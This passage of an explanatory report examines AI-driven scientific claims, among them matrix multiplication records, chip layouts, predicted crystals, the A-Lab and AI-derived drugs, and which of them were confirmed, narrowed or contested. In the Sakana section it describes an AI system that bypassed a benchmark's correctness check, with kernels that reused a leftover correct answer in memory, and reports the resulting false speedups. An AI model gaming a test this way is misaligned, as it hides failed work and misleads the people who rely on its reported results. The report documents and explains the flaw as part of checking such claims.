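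But Winograd's identity works only if *a*₂*b*₂ equals *b*₂*a*₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. His method therefore can't be applied to a matrix divided into blocks, which is how people use such methods on large matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods both work on blocks. If you apply AlphaEvolve's repeatedly, the work for an *n* × *n* matrix grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's. Other methods have even lower exponents, so AlphaEvolve's record is only for this size of matrix.

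DeepMind had found a 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices in 2022 with an earlier system, AlphaTensor, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) then removed the need for complex numbers in the 48-multiplication method.

| Method | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Other conditions |
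|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, used twice (1969) | 49 | Yes | None |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | No | None |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | No | Must be able to divide by 2 |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Yes | Only where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Yes | Uses complex numbers |
| Dumas (2025) | 48 | Yes | Not where 1 + 1 = 0 |

DeepMind's claim is confirmed for methods that work on blocks, the setting its paper specifies. The broader claim that nobody had ever beaten 49 multiplications is false. Researchers have since improved the method, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents another version with 48 multiplications.

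### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that also built the AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes CUDA kernels. These are small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two matrices, on an Nvidia graphics processor. Sakana reported that the system's kernels were often 10 to 100 times as fast as the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It also published the kernels, so anyone with a suitable processor could time them.

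Readers re-ran Sakana's code almost immediately. An X user called main_horse tried a matrix-multiplication kernel that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch, and found that it was about three times slower. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's o3-mini model what was wrong with the code, and it found a mistake in seconds. With the mistake fixed, the kernel gave correct answers but was still about three times slower than PyTorch. Beyer also noticed that Sakana's own test had timed the kernel twice with very different results, which should have been a warning.

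The test was faulty because it ran the PyTorch version first and left the correct answer in the processor's memory. The AI's kernel could then be assigned the same memory for its own output, with the answer still in it. A kernel that did almost nothing would then seem to have produced the right answer almost instantly. A tester can prevent this by filling the memory with meaningless numbers before each run.

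Sakana acknowledged the problem within days and apologized. It said that its system had bypassed the correctness check in some cases and exploited other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company tightened the test and said it would revise its paper. In September 2025 its researchers published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, along with new kernels. The original claim counts as narrowed, because some kernels are faster than PyTorch but the largest reported speedups were false.

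### Google's chip layouts

Outsiders could settle the Sakana case in a day because they had the code and the hardware. A dispute over a Google system for designing chips has lasted for years, largely because outsiders have lacked some of what they need to check its results.

In June 2021, *Nature* published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google. Chip designers must decide where to put a chip's large components, called macros, most of which are blocks of memory. A poor layout needs longer wires, which make the chip slower and use more power. Google trained a system to place macros one at a time using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score. The score depended on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they were. The paper reported that in under six hours the system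 produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and that Google had used it to design its own AI chips.

The first objection came from another group at Google, led by Satrajit Chatterjee. The group compared the system with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that help, and concluded that the older method did at least as well. Google declined to publish the group's paper, saying it didn't meet the company's standards.

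Google released code called Circuit Training in January 2022, but part of it was available only in compiled form, which people can run but not read. Google's chip designs from the *Nature* paper weren't public either. To try to replicate the result, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the missing parts of the code and tested the system on public chip designs. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they presented in March 2023, reported that simulated annealing and commercial software generally did better. They also found that Google's code used a starting layout from commercial software, and that results got worse without it.

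Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, criticized the paper more broadly the same year, arguing that it used weak baselines and left out essential details. In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question and that the journal was investigating. Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he had written for the journal in 2021.

Google's main reply is that the San Diego team didn't run the method as published. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, made this argument in *That Chip Has Sailed* in November 2024. The original system was trained on other chip designs before it started on a new one, and the San Diego team skipped this pre-training. The team also used half as many graphics processors and about a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience for the system. Google's researchers added that the test chips used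 outdated manufacturing technology and that removing the starting layout made no difference in their own experiments.

These are serious objections, because a system that learns from experience can easily do worse with less training. But the San Diego team had good reasons for some of its choices. Google had not released a pre-trained model when the team ran its tests, and Google's documentation reported results for training from scratch. Designs that use the latest manufacturing technology are also usually confidential.

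*Nature* ended its investigation in September 2024 without retracting the paper. It removed the warning and published an addendum from Google's researchers, who released a pre-trained model and named the system AlphaChip. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips. This suggests its engineers find the system useful, but outsiders can't tell from it whether another method would have done better on the same designs. Markov repeated his criticisms in *Communications of the ACM* that November. He worked at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, so both sides had a commercial interest in the answer.

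The claim remains contested. To settle it, independent researchers would have to compare a fully pre-trained AlphaChip with well-tuned simulated annealing and current commercial software, using modern public chip designs and computing budgets that both sides accept.

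## Checking predicted and synthesized materials

Checking a claim about a new material may require a furnace, an X-ray machine and a search through old journals, in addition to the skill and computing power needed to check a proof or a program. This is because the claim usually has three parts: the crystal is stable, somebody has made it, and it is new. One part can be true without the others. Most crystals that AI systems have predicted exist only as calculations, and a laboratory can make a stable crystal without knowing that other chemists made it decades earlier.

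### Ranking crystals by energy

To decide whether a predicted crystal is stable, chemists compare its calculated energy with that of anything else its atoms could form. Suppose the only known compound of two imaginary elements, A and B, is AB, with an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, where the pure elements count as zero. An AI system then predicts AB₃. Its atoms could instead form a mixture, half of them in AB and half in pure B, with an average energy of −0.50 eV per atom. If the calculated energy of AB₃ is −0.55 eV per atom, it is stable. If it is −0.45, AB₃ is metastable, meaning that it could lower its energy by breaking up but might still last indefinitely, as diamond does.

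Each stable compound makes the test harder for others. Another predicted compound, AB₂, with an energy of −0.68, would be more stable than a mixture of AB and B, which averages −0.67, but less stable than a mixture of AB and AB₃, which averages −0.70. This is why most of GNoME's 2.2 million structures failed the test once DeepMind compared them with each other.

These margins are small enough for errors in the calculation to matter. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, yet the usual calculation puts it 0.12 eV per atom above more stable alternatives. In the corrected A-Lab paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) suggest that this error made a related compound, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable when it isn't. Whenever the A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, it got LaMnO₃ instead.

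Even a correct calculation doesn't mean a chemist can make the crystal. Of the 57 targets in the corrected paper, 50 were calculated to be stable and seven to be slightly metastable. The researchers saw no clear relationship between a target's calculated energy and whether the robots made it. They attributed 11 of the 17 failures to reactions that were too slow for the A-Lab's standard four hours of heating.

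### Ordered models of disordered crystals

A more common problem is that the calculated crystal is more ordered than the synthesized one. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, have the same structure, and in a crystal that contains both, sodium and potassium occupy one set of positions at random. Chemists call this compositional disorder, and describe each position as, say, 70% sodium and 30% potassium. The proportions can vary continuously, which gives a series of crystals known as a solid solution.

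The usual calculations can't represent a position in a crystal as 30% occupied by an element. The modeller has to put a whole atom in each position, usually in a regular arrangement. The result is formally a different crystal from one whose atoms are randomly mixed.

The ordered model can then look new even if chemists have known the disordered crystal for years. The Materials Project, the database where the A-Lab got its targets, contains no disordered compounds. It labels a crystal "theoretical" if it isn't in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of structures that chemists have measured. An ordered model gets this label even if the ICSD lists the disordered version. The label has the same limit as "open" on Bloom's site of Erdős problems, which means only that the site has no record of a solution.

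Some crystals really are ordered, such as double perovskites in which two metals alternate regularly. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that if a new crystal differs from a known one only in its ordering, its discoverers have to prove that the order is real.

### Identifying a powder with X-rays

X-ray diffraction can often show whether the order is real. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. The strength of each reflection depends on which atoms are where. A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so a single scan gives a graph with a peak for each spacing.

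Chemists interpret the graph by a method called Rietveld refinement:

1. The chemist lists the crystals that might be in the powder, including leftover ingredients and unwanted products.
2. A computer calculates the graph that these crystals would produce together.
3. It adjusts the size of each crystal's repeating unit, the positions of the atoms and the amount of each crystal until the calculated graph is as close as possible to the measured one.
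4. The chemist looks for peaks that the calculation missed and for values that are physically impossible.

A close match can still be misleading, because different crystals can produce almost the same graph. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the graph hardly changes if a tin atom (50 electrons) and an antimony atom (51) swap places. Leeman and colleagues therefore recommend trying to explain the graph with known compounds before concluding that there is a new one. They add that many chemical societies require a separate measurement of the elements in the sample.

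For example, they analyzed an A-Lab sample whose target was Mg₃NiO₄, with magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement. This arrangement would produce an extra peak at about 21.1°, but the measured graph doesn't have one, so there is no sign of the predicted order.

The size of the repeating unit gives the proportions of the two metals. The A-Lab team put it at 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). It is 4.214 for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide, and in a solid solution of the two it changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The sample's value is about 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, which fits three parts magnesium to one part nickel. The powder therefore had the intended composition, but it was a disordered solid solution of a kind chemists have studied for many years.

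### GNoME's stable crystals

Sources differ on how many stable crystals GNoME predicted. DeepMind's announcement gave 380,000, and the database released with the GNoME paper had 384,870 entries in early 2024. In slides, Aykol (2024), a GNoME researcher, put the number of new stable materials at more than 400,000. The paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), described the result as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

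The 736 crystals that outside laboratories had already made are a fair test of the method, because the laboratories weren't following GNoME's predictions. But chemists tend to make compounds that resemble ones they already know, so these 736 may not be typical of GNoME's other predictions.

Cheetham and Seshadri, who counted the unusable radioactive compounds, also checked whether the crystals were plausible and new. They looked through the first 250 of 2,047 entries in the GNoME Explorer, an online selection from the database, and found several kinds of problem. TbSmF₃₀ contains far more fluorine than its two metals could normally bind, and its predicted structure includes whole fluorine molecules, which the two chemists had never seen in a fluoride. The predicted structure of TbSmSeO₂ puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, even though their ions have the same charge and nearly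 the same size. The two metals would almost certainly mix, which would give the compound the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

Because they had been looking for problems in that sample, they also picked ten entries at random from the full database. For each of the ten, they found a corresponding known structure in the ICSD, usually a more symmetrical one. In one entry, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, hafnium and zirconium are so similar that they would almost certainly share positions, and niobium would probably share them too. With those positions shared, the entry has the structure of a known compound, Zr₄Ir₂N.

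Ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the database's entries had no known counterpart, ten random picks would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. The result is good evidence that most of the predictions are variations on known crystals, but tens of thousands could be exceptions.

Statistics on the whole database support the chemists' suspicion about disorder. Putting similar metals in separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical and often removes its center of symmetry, a point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's database, which account for about a third of the entries, all lack such a center. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks one, and it accounts for about 1% of the structures.

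Cheetham and Seshadri found the overall compositions credible and expected the database to include some strikingly novel compounds, although they had not yet found one. They objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word they reserve for compounds with a demonstrated use.

DeepMind told the news site 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by all the claims in the paper and that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. Those syntheses show that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they don't resolve the objection that many of the other predictions are ordered versions of known disordered crystals. The claim of a tenfold expansion remains contested.

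### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

Microsoft's MatterGen, which the company's researchers described in *Nature* in January 2025, generates crystal structures with a requested property. The team asked for a crystal with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. One of the crystals MatterGen proposed was TaCr₂O₆, which researchers in Shenzhen tried to make. Microsoft's team reported that the sample was a disordered version of the predicted structure and had a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals.

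Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, concluded that the material was already known. Chemists had reported a disordered tantalum chromium oxide with equal amounts of the two metals in 1971, and others worked out its structure in 1972. The published drawings of the old and new structures look different, but rotating one by 90° puts the atoms in the same places, within measurement error. The repeating units differ in length by 0.6% in one direction and by less than 0.1% in the other two.

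The Microsoft team had checked whether MatterGen's predictions were new by comparing them with a reference set that included the 1972 structure. MatterGen's training data also contained three ordered models of the same oxide, which is a form of leakage. Juelsholt thinks the comparison failed partly because there are many ways to choose a crystal's repeating unit, so the software could treat two descriptions of similar structures as different crystals.

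The best argument that the oxide is new is its ratio of metals, since nobody had reported an oxide with exactly one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms. But tantalum and chromium form a solid solution with this structure at any proportion up to about 65% tantalum. Juelsholt argues that a new composition in a known series is important only if it has some other important feature, such as an unusually useful property. The known oxide has a higher bulk modulus, 181 gigapascals, so the new composition had no such advantage.

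The sample probably didn't have the predicted ratio of tantalum to chromium either. In the Microsoft team's refinement, the value for atomic vibration was zero, which is impossible because atoms in a crystal always move. An error in this value also distorts the estimated proportions of the metals. When Juelsholt repeated the refinement with realistic vibrations, the metals were 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, which is closer to the oxide from 1971 than to MatterGen's prediction. The sample also contained about 10% chromium oxide as an impurity, compared with 2% in the original analysis.

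The new figures are uncertain too. Juelsholt had to assume a correction for the X-ray instrument to get realistic vibrations, and the MatterGen paper doesn't describe the instrument in detail. Using much smaller vibrations still gave 41% tantalum, so the correction may not matter much, but a new scan on a well-documented instrument would be better evidence.

Juelsholt didn't contact the MatterGen team before publishing, so the critique doesn't include a response from Microsoft. The team had acknowledged in its paper that disorder was a problem, and Juelsholt could redo the analysis only because Microsoft had released the X-ray data. On the present evidence, the material that the team reported as new is a rediscovery. Juelsholt found no other previously reported compounds among the predictions that Microsoft has published, apart from some iron-based oxides that the team itself had said were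 probably ordered versions of disordered crystals.

### The A-Lab's 17 days

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was designed to make predicted crystals faster than people could. *Nature* published the A-Lab paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), on the day DeepMind announced GNoME. The team, which later changed the title, reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

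The process had several steps:

- **Choosing targets.** Software selected "theoretical" crystals from the Materials Project that were stable or nearly so. It removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. After it also removed crystals that would react with air, 146 candidates remained, and the team chose those with readily available ingredients.
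- **Choosing recipes.** AI models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target, along with a temperature.
- **Making the powder.** Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan.
- **Identifying the product.** A neural network proposed which crystals were present, and another AI system did a Rietveld refinement to confirm them and estimate the amounts.
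- **Trying again.** If the target made up no more than half of the product, a further program suggested a different recipe.

The A-Lab ran 353 experiments this way, about 21 a day. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target, according to the corrected paper.

According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the automated refinement on only eight scans, all of the same compound, Li₂MnO₃. They then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The A-Lab's targets, by contrast, contained 33 elements in total, and many of the products were mixtures.

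Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, pointed out "very serious problems" soon after the paper appeared, according to Chemistry World (2024). Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, saw the concerns he posted on X and suggested a fuller analysis. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could refine the scans better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

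### Four kinds of error

Palgrave, Schoop and their co-authors went through all 43 compounds that the A-Lab team said it had made, which were the 41 plus two that needed human help. They counted errors in the 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product. They found at least one error in 35 of these:

| Error | Samples affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit to the X-ray graph was too poor to identify the compound | 18 | KMn₃O₆, where the calculation missed some major peaks |
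| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, where it used a disordered structure |
| There was no evidence of the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆, which has the same composition as a known disordered crystal |
| The team identified the compound correctly, but other chemists had already reported it | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The numbers add up to more than 36 because some samples had several errors.

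The most common error was reporting an ordered structure without evidence of the order. Five of the compounds are oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. For the version with tin, the ordered and disordered structures have almost identical X-ray diffraction patterns, so X-rays couldn't have shown that the A-Lab had made the ordered one. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide.

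In other cases X-rays could distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one. If the magnesium and nickel in Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ were ordered as predicted, one peak would be 59% as high as the tallest, compared with 33% if they were disordered. The A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimated this peak's height, which is evidence against the predicted order.

The one sample without any of the four errors was CaFe₂P₂O₉, but it was also no longer new when the paper came out. The corrected supplement cites a 2023 article describing it as a natural mineral called crocobelonite. That article appeared after the A-Lab team first submitted its paper, so this mistake is much more understandable than missing a compound from the 1980s.

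Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their refinements were imperfect because they had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they acknowledged that other fits might be better. But their strongest argument hardly depends on those fits, because anyone can look up the disordered compounds in the ICSD, and it was up to the A-Lab team to show that its products were different.

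Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who wasn't involved in either paper, also thought that the AI had mistaken variants of a compound for new compounds. She explained that one metal can replace some of another in an inorganic solid without changing the crystal structure, whereas a change in a molecular substance's composition usually alters the structure in an obvious way. She considered the A-Lab's approach interesting and worth publishing, but thought it still needed a knowledgeable person to work out what the robots had made.

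### *Nature*'s correction

*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) amended the paper just over two years after its publication. Juelsholt cites a January 2026 news report about the correction.

In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues say that readers misinterpreted their claims of novelty. They say they meant that the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This would have been hard to guess from the original title, which used the phrase "novel materials". The new title uses "inorganic materials" instead.

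The team also refined the X-ray scans again by hand and looked for known compounds that could explain the peaks as well as the target did. Independent reviewers assessed this work. The team concluded that the A-Lab had been right about 36 of 40 compounds. For the other four, the scans were too similar to those of known compounds for X-rays alone to show whether it was right. They also dropped Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because they had included it in the training data by mistake, so it was not new even to the platform.

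The reanalysis is better evidence than the original automated refinement, but it isn't replication. The researchers reanalysed their own scans, and the correction doesn't report that anyone made the compounds again or measured their composition by another method. Many samples also contained large amounts of other products.

A table in the corrected supplement largely supports the critics on novelty. It covers the 36 confirmed compounds, the four inconclusive ones and the two that people helped to make. For 38 of these 42 compounds, it cites an earlier report of the same compound or a closely related one. The exceptions are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄.

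These four are the best remaining candidates for new compounds, but the evidence for each is weak. The team that reported CaNi(PO₃)₄ says it probably belongs to a known family. Leeman and colleagues saw no evidence that its metals were ordered, and they considered the fit for KBaPrWO₆ too poor to be reliable. The other two aren't among the 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product.

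### Why the counts differ

The critics and the A-Lab team both use the number 36, but for different sets of compounds:

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 43 | Everything the critics examined: the original 41 plus Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂, which the A-Lab made only after people intervened |
| 41 | The compounds that the original paper credited to the A-Lab working on its own |
| 40 | The 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
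| 36, in the critique | The 43 without seven in which the target made up less than half of the product |
| 36, in the correction | The 40 without four that were inconclusive |

Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds that needed help are therefore in the critics' 36 but not in the authors' 36. Removing Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ also reduced the number of targets from 58 to 57. The reported success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57).

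Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. The A-Lab team counts a target as made if the product is a disordered version with the same composition and basic structure, arguing that databases of calculated crystals can't represent disorder. The critics reply that this amounts to changing the prediction after seeing the result, and that the disordered version is usually a compound chemists already knew.

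The two groups also disagree about what some of the powders contain. Leeman and colleagues thought that half of the 36 fits they assessed were too poor to show what the A-Lab had made. The A-Lab team says that in each of its 36 successes, it could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. The team's new refinements are public, so other crystallographers can check them, but X-rays alone won't distinguish two structures that produce nearly the same diffraction pattern.

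The A-Lab claim counts as narrowed. The A-Lab team no longer claims that the compounds were new to science, but maintains that the robots made most of them. *Nature* issued a correction rather than a retraction, although Leeman and colleagues had described the discovery of unknown materials as the paper's central claim. Readers could still miss the change. In the copy on PubMed Central, a free archive of research papers, the corrected abstract reports 36 compounds, but a one-line summary below it still refers to "41 novel compounds".

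## Testing drug candidates in patients

Chemists can confirm a new molecule's structure within days, but this doesn't show whether it will help a patient. A molecule can block the protein its designers chose and still not treat the disease, if that protein plays little part in it. Companies test whether the drug works through a series of trials in people, which usually takes years.

### What each phase can show

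AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a website that follows drugs made with AI, summarizes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the three phases:

| Phase | Usual size | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| 2 | A few hundred patients at most | Are there signs of benefit, and which side effects appear? | About 33% |
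| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Is it better than the existing options, and does it stay safe when many more people take it? | 25% to 30% |

Companies often begin phase 2 with a small trial, known as phase 2a, that looks mainly at safety and only incidentally at benefit.

To measure a drug's benefit, researchers need a group of patients who take a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient, because many patients improve without any drug. In one trial of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, 71.4% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 10.7% of those on a placebo, according to Takeda (2026), the Japanese company developing it. Without the placebo group, Takeda would have credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. In diseases that steadily get worse, patients on a good drug may still decline, and only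 a comparison with a placebo group can show that they are declining more slowly.

The comparison is fair if chance decides who gets the drug and if neither patients nor doctors know who got it until the end. A doctor who knows that a patient got the drug may, for example, rate that patient's rash as milder than it is.

Before the trial starts, the researchers also choose a primary endpoint, the main measure they will use to judge it. They usually measure many other things, and some may look good by luck. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, it has a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten independent measures. In a phase 2a trial the primary endpoint is often safety, so a company can truthfully announce that a trial "met its primary endpoint" even if the drug did not help patients.

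### What "AI-discovered" can mean

There is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. The AI may have picked the target (the protein the drug acts on), designed the molecule, proposed a new use for an existing drug, or just helped chemists screen more molecules than they could have tested by hand.

The best evidence of benefit so far is for a new use of an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI proposed treating Covid-19 with baricitinib, an arthritis pill they had identified using software that searches a large network of medical facts. In the British RECOVERY trial, which included 8,156 hospital patients, 12% of those who got baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who got only usual care. The patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, but this matters less when the outcome is death. The FDA approved baricitinib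 for adults in hospital with Covid-19 in May 2022. The claim counts as confirmed, although the AI didn't discover the drug. AI research assistants have since proposed other new uses for old drugs, but researchers have tested those only in cells.

A trial can't show how much of the work on a drug an AI did, and neither can the drug's patents. The law firm Steptoe points out that both patents on rentosertib, a lung drug that its maker promotes as AI-designed, name only human inventors. But a US court ruled in 2022 that only people can be inventors, so the patents would name only people even if the software had done most of the work.

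### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has one of the strongest claims to being an AI-discovered drug, because its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug is intended for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Existing treatments slow IPF but don't stop it.

Insilico's software searched data on genes and proteins from scarred tissue and ranked a protein called TNIK highly as a target. Insilico acknowledges in *AI Meets IPF*, a post on Springer Nature Communities, that researchers had already studied TNIK in cancer. Its use in fibrosis was new. A second program then generated molecules to fit a particular pocket in the protein. It took about 18 months to get from the target search to a candidate ready for safety studies, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis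 in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025). The company then tested the drug's safety in a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy people.

The phase 2a results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Seventy-one patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The primary endpoint was safety, measured by the share of patients who had at least one adverse event (any medical problem during the trial, whatever its cause). AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the results:

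| Group | Patients | At least one adverse event | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 patients |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 patients |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 patients |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 patients |

Insilico's researchers concluded from the similar rates of adverse events in the third column that the drug was safe and well tolerated. But this measure counts a mild stomach upset the same as liver damage. Serious adverse events were about twice as common at the highest dose as on placebo (39% against 18%), and patients most often stopped treatment because of liver problems and diarrhoea.

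Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 mg a day and fell by an average of 20.3 in those on the placebo, a difference of about 119. This result drew attention, and any increase is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse.

The uncertainty is large, though. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the high-dose group and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. Combining the two gives a rough interval of −10 to 250 millilitres for the difference between the groups, so the drug could have a large benefit or none. In a group of 18, one patient whose capacity happens to rise by 400 millilitres raises the average by about 22 millilitres.

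The apparent benefit has also shrunk since Insilico first announced it in November 2024. At that time the company said the placebo group had lost 62.3 millilitres, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements in midstage lung disease*. The published paper gave a smaller loss for the placebo group and the same figure for the high-dose group, so the apparent benefit fell by about a quarter. Results on quality of life were mostly inconclusive, although patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing.

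Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who wasn't involved in the trial, was concerned that rentosertib gave no additional benefit to patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the two standard drugs at the time. In Saintsing's *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, Cruwys says he would want to explain this before starting a larger trial, because a new drug that adds nothing to the existing ones would struggle to replace them. He also noted that Insilico had used the same kinds of data and animal tests as other companies whose IPF drugs later failed. However, the trial had too few patients to prove rentosertib's main benefit or to rule out an added benefit for patients on the standard drugs.

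Insilico began a phase 3 trial in July 2026. It plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 centres in China and give them rentosertib or a placebo for a year, according to *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026). The primary endpoint this time is the yearly loss of lung capacity, so the trial will test directly whether the drug works. IntuitionLabs reports that the first patient took a dose on 9 September, so full results can't arrive before late 2027. A separate phase 2a trial in the United States was due to include 60 patients, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

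Insilico's phase 3 trial of rentosertib is fairly small for this disease. Nerandomilast, a conventional IPF drug, went from a 12-week phase 2 trial with 147 patients (AJMC, 2024) to a year-long phase 3 trial with 1,177 patients in 36 countries (AJMC, 2025). In that larger trial, 78% of the patients were already taking a standard drug, so it could also test the kind of combination that concerns Cruwys, whereas Insilico's trial tests rentosertib on its own. The FDA approved nerandomilast in October 2025. Rentosertib has an encouraging early result but no conclusive one yet.

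### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is much further along. Takeda compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older psoriasis pill, in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. Results after 16 weeks were:

| | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
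| Completely clear skin, first trial | 33.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Completely clear skin, second trial | 25.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |

The last two rows use the stricter of two common scoring systems. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and the second trial repeated the result of the first. More patients had an adverse event on zasocitinib (62.1%) than on placebo (46.9%), and more had a serious one (3.0% compared with under 1%). The most common adverse events were colds and other respiratory infections, and acne.

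A later trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib (Sotyktu), a newer pill that acts on the same protein. Stein Gold, who led the trial, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib. The FDA has begun a priority review of zasocitinib and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

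If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI-discovered drug. Whether this is accurate depends on what counts as AI. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the molecule with Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, and later sold it to Takeda. It targets TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive the inflammation in psoriasis. Blocking TYK2 without also blocking three related enzymes was difficult because the pockets where a drug would normally bind are almost identical in all four.

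Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes how the two companies approached this from 2016. Their main tool was free energy perturbation, a simulation that calculates how much more tightly a molecule would bind to a protein if chemists swapped one of its groups of atoms for another. The simulation uses the physics of how atoms attract and repel each other, whereas a machine-learning model would look for patterns in earlier experiments. Extrapolations likewise reports that the team used a physics-based platform from its first promising molecules to the final improvements.

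The companies first targeted the part of TYK2 that carries out its chemical reaction. They switched to the part that regulates the enzyme after other researchers published promising data about that part. So people made one of the project's most important choices by reading the literature. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, says the AI label is disputed because the project used physics-based modelling and a target that had already been validated.

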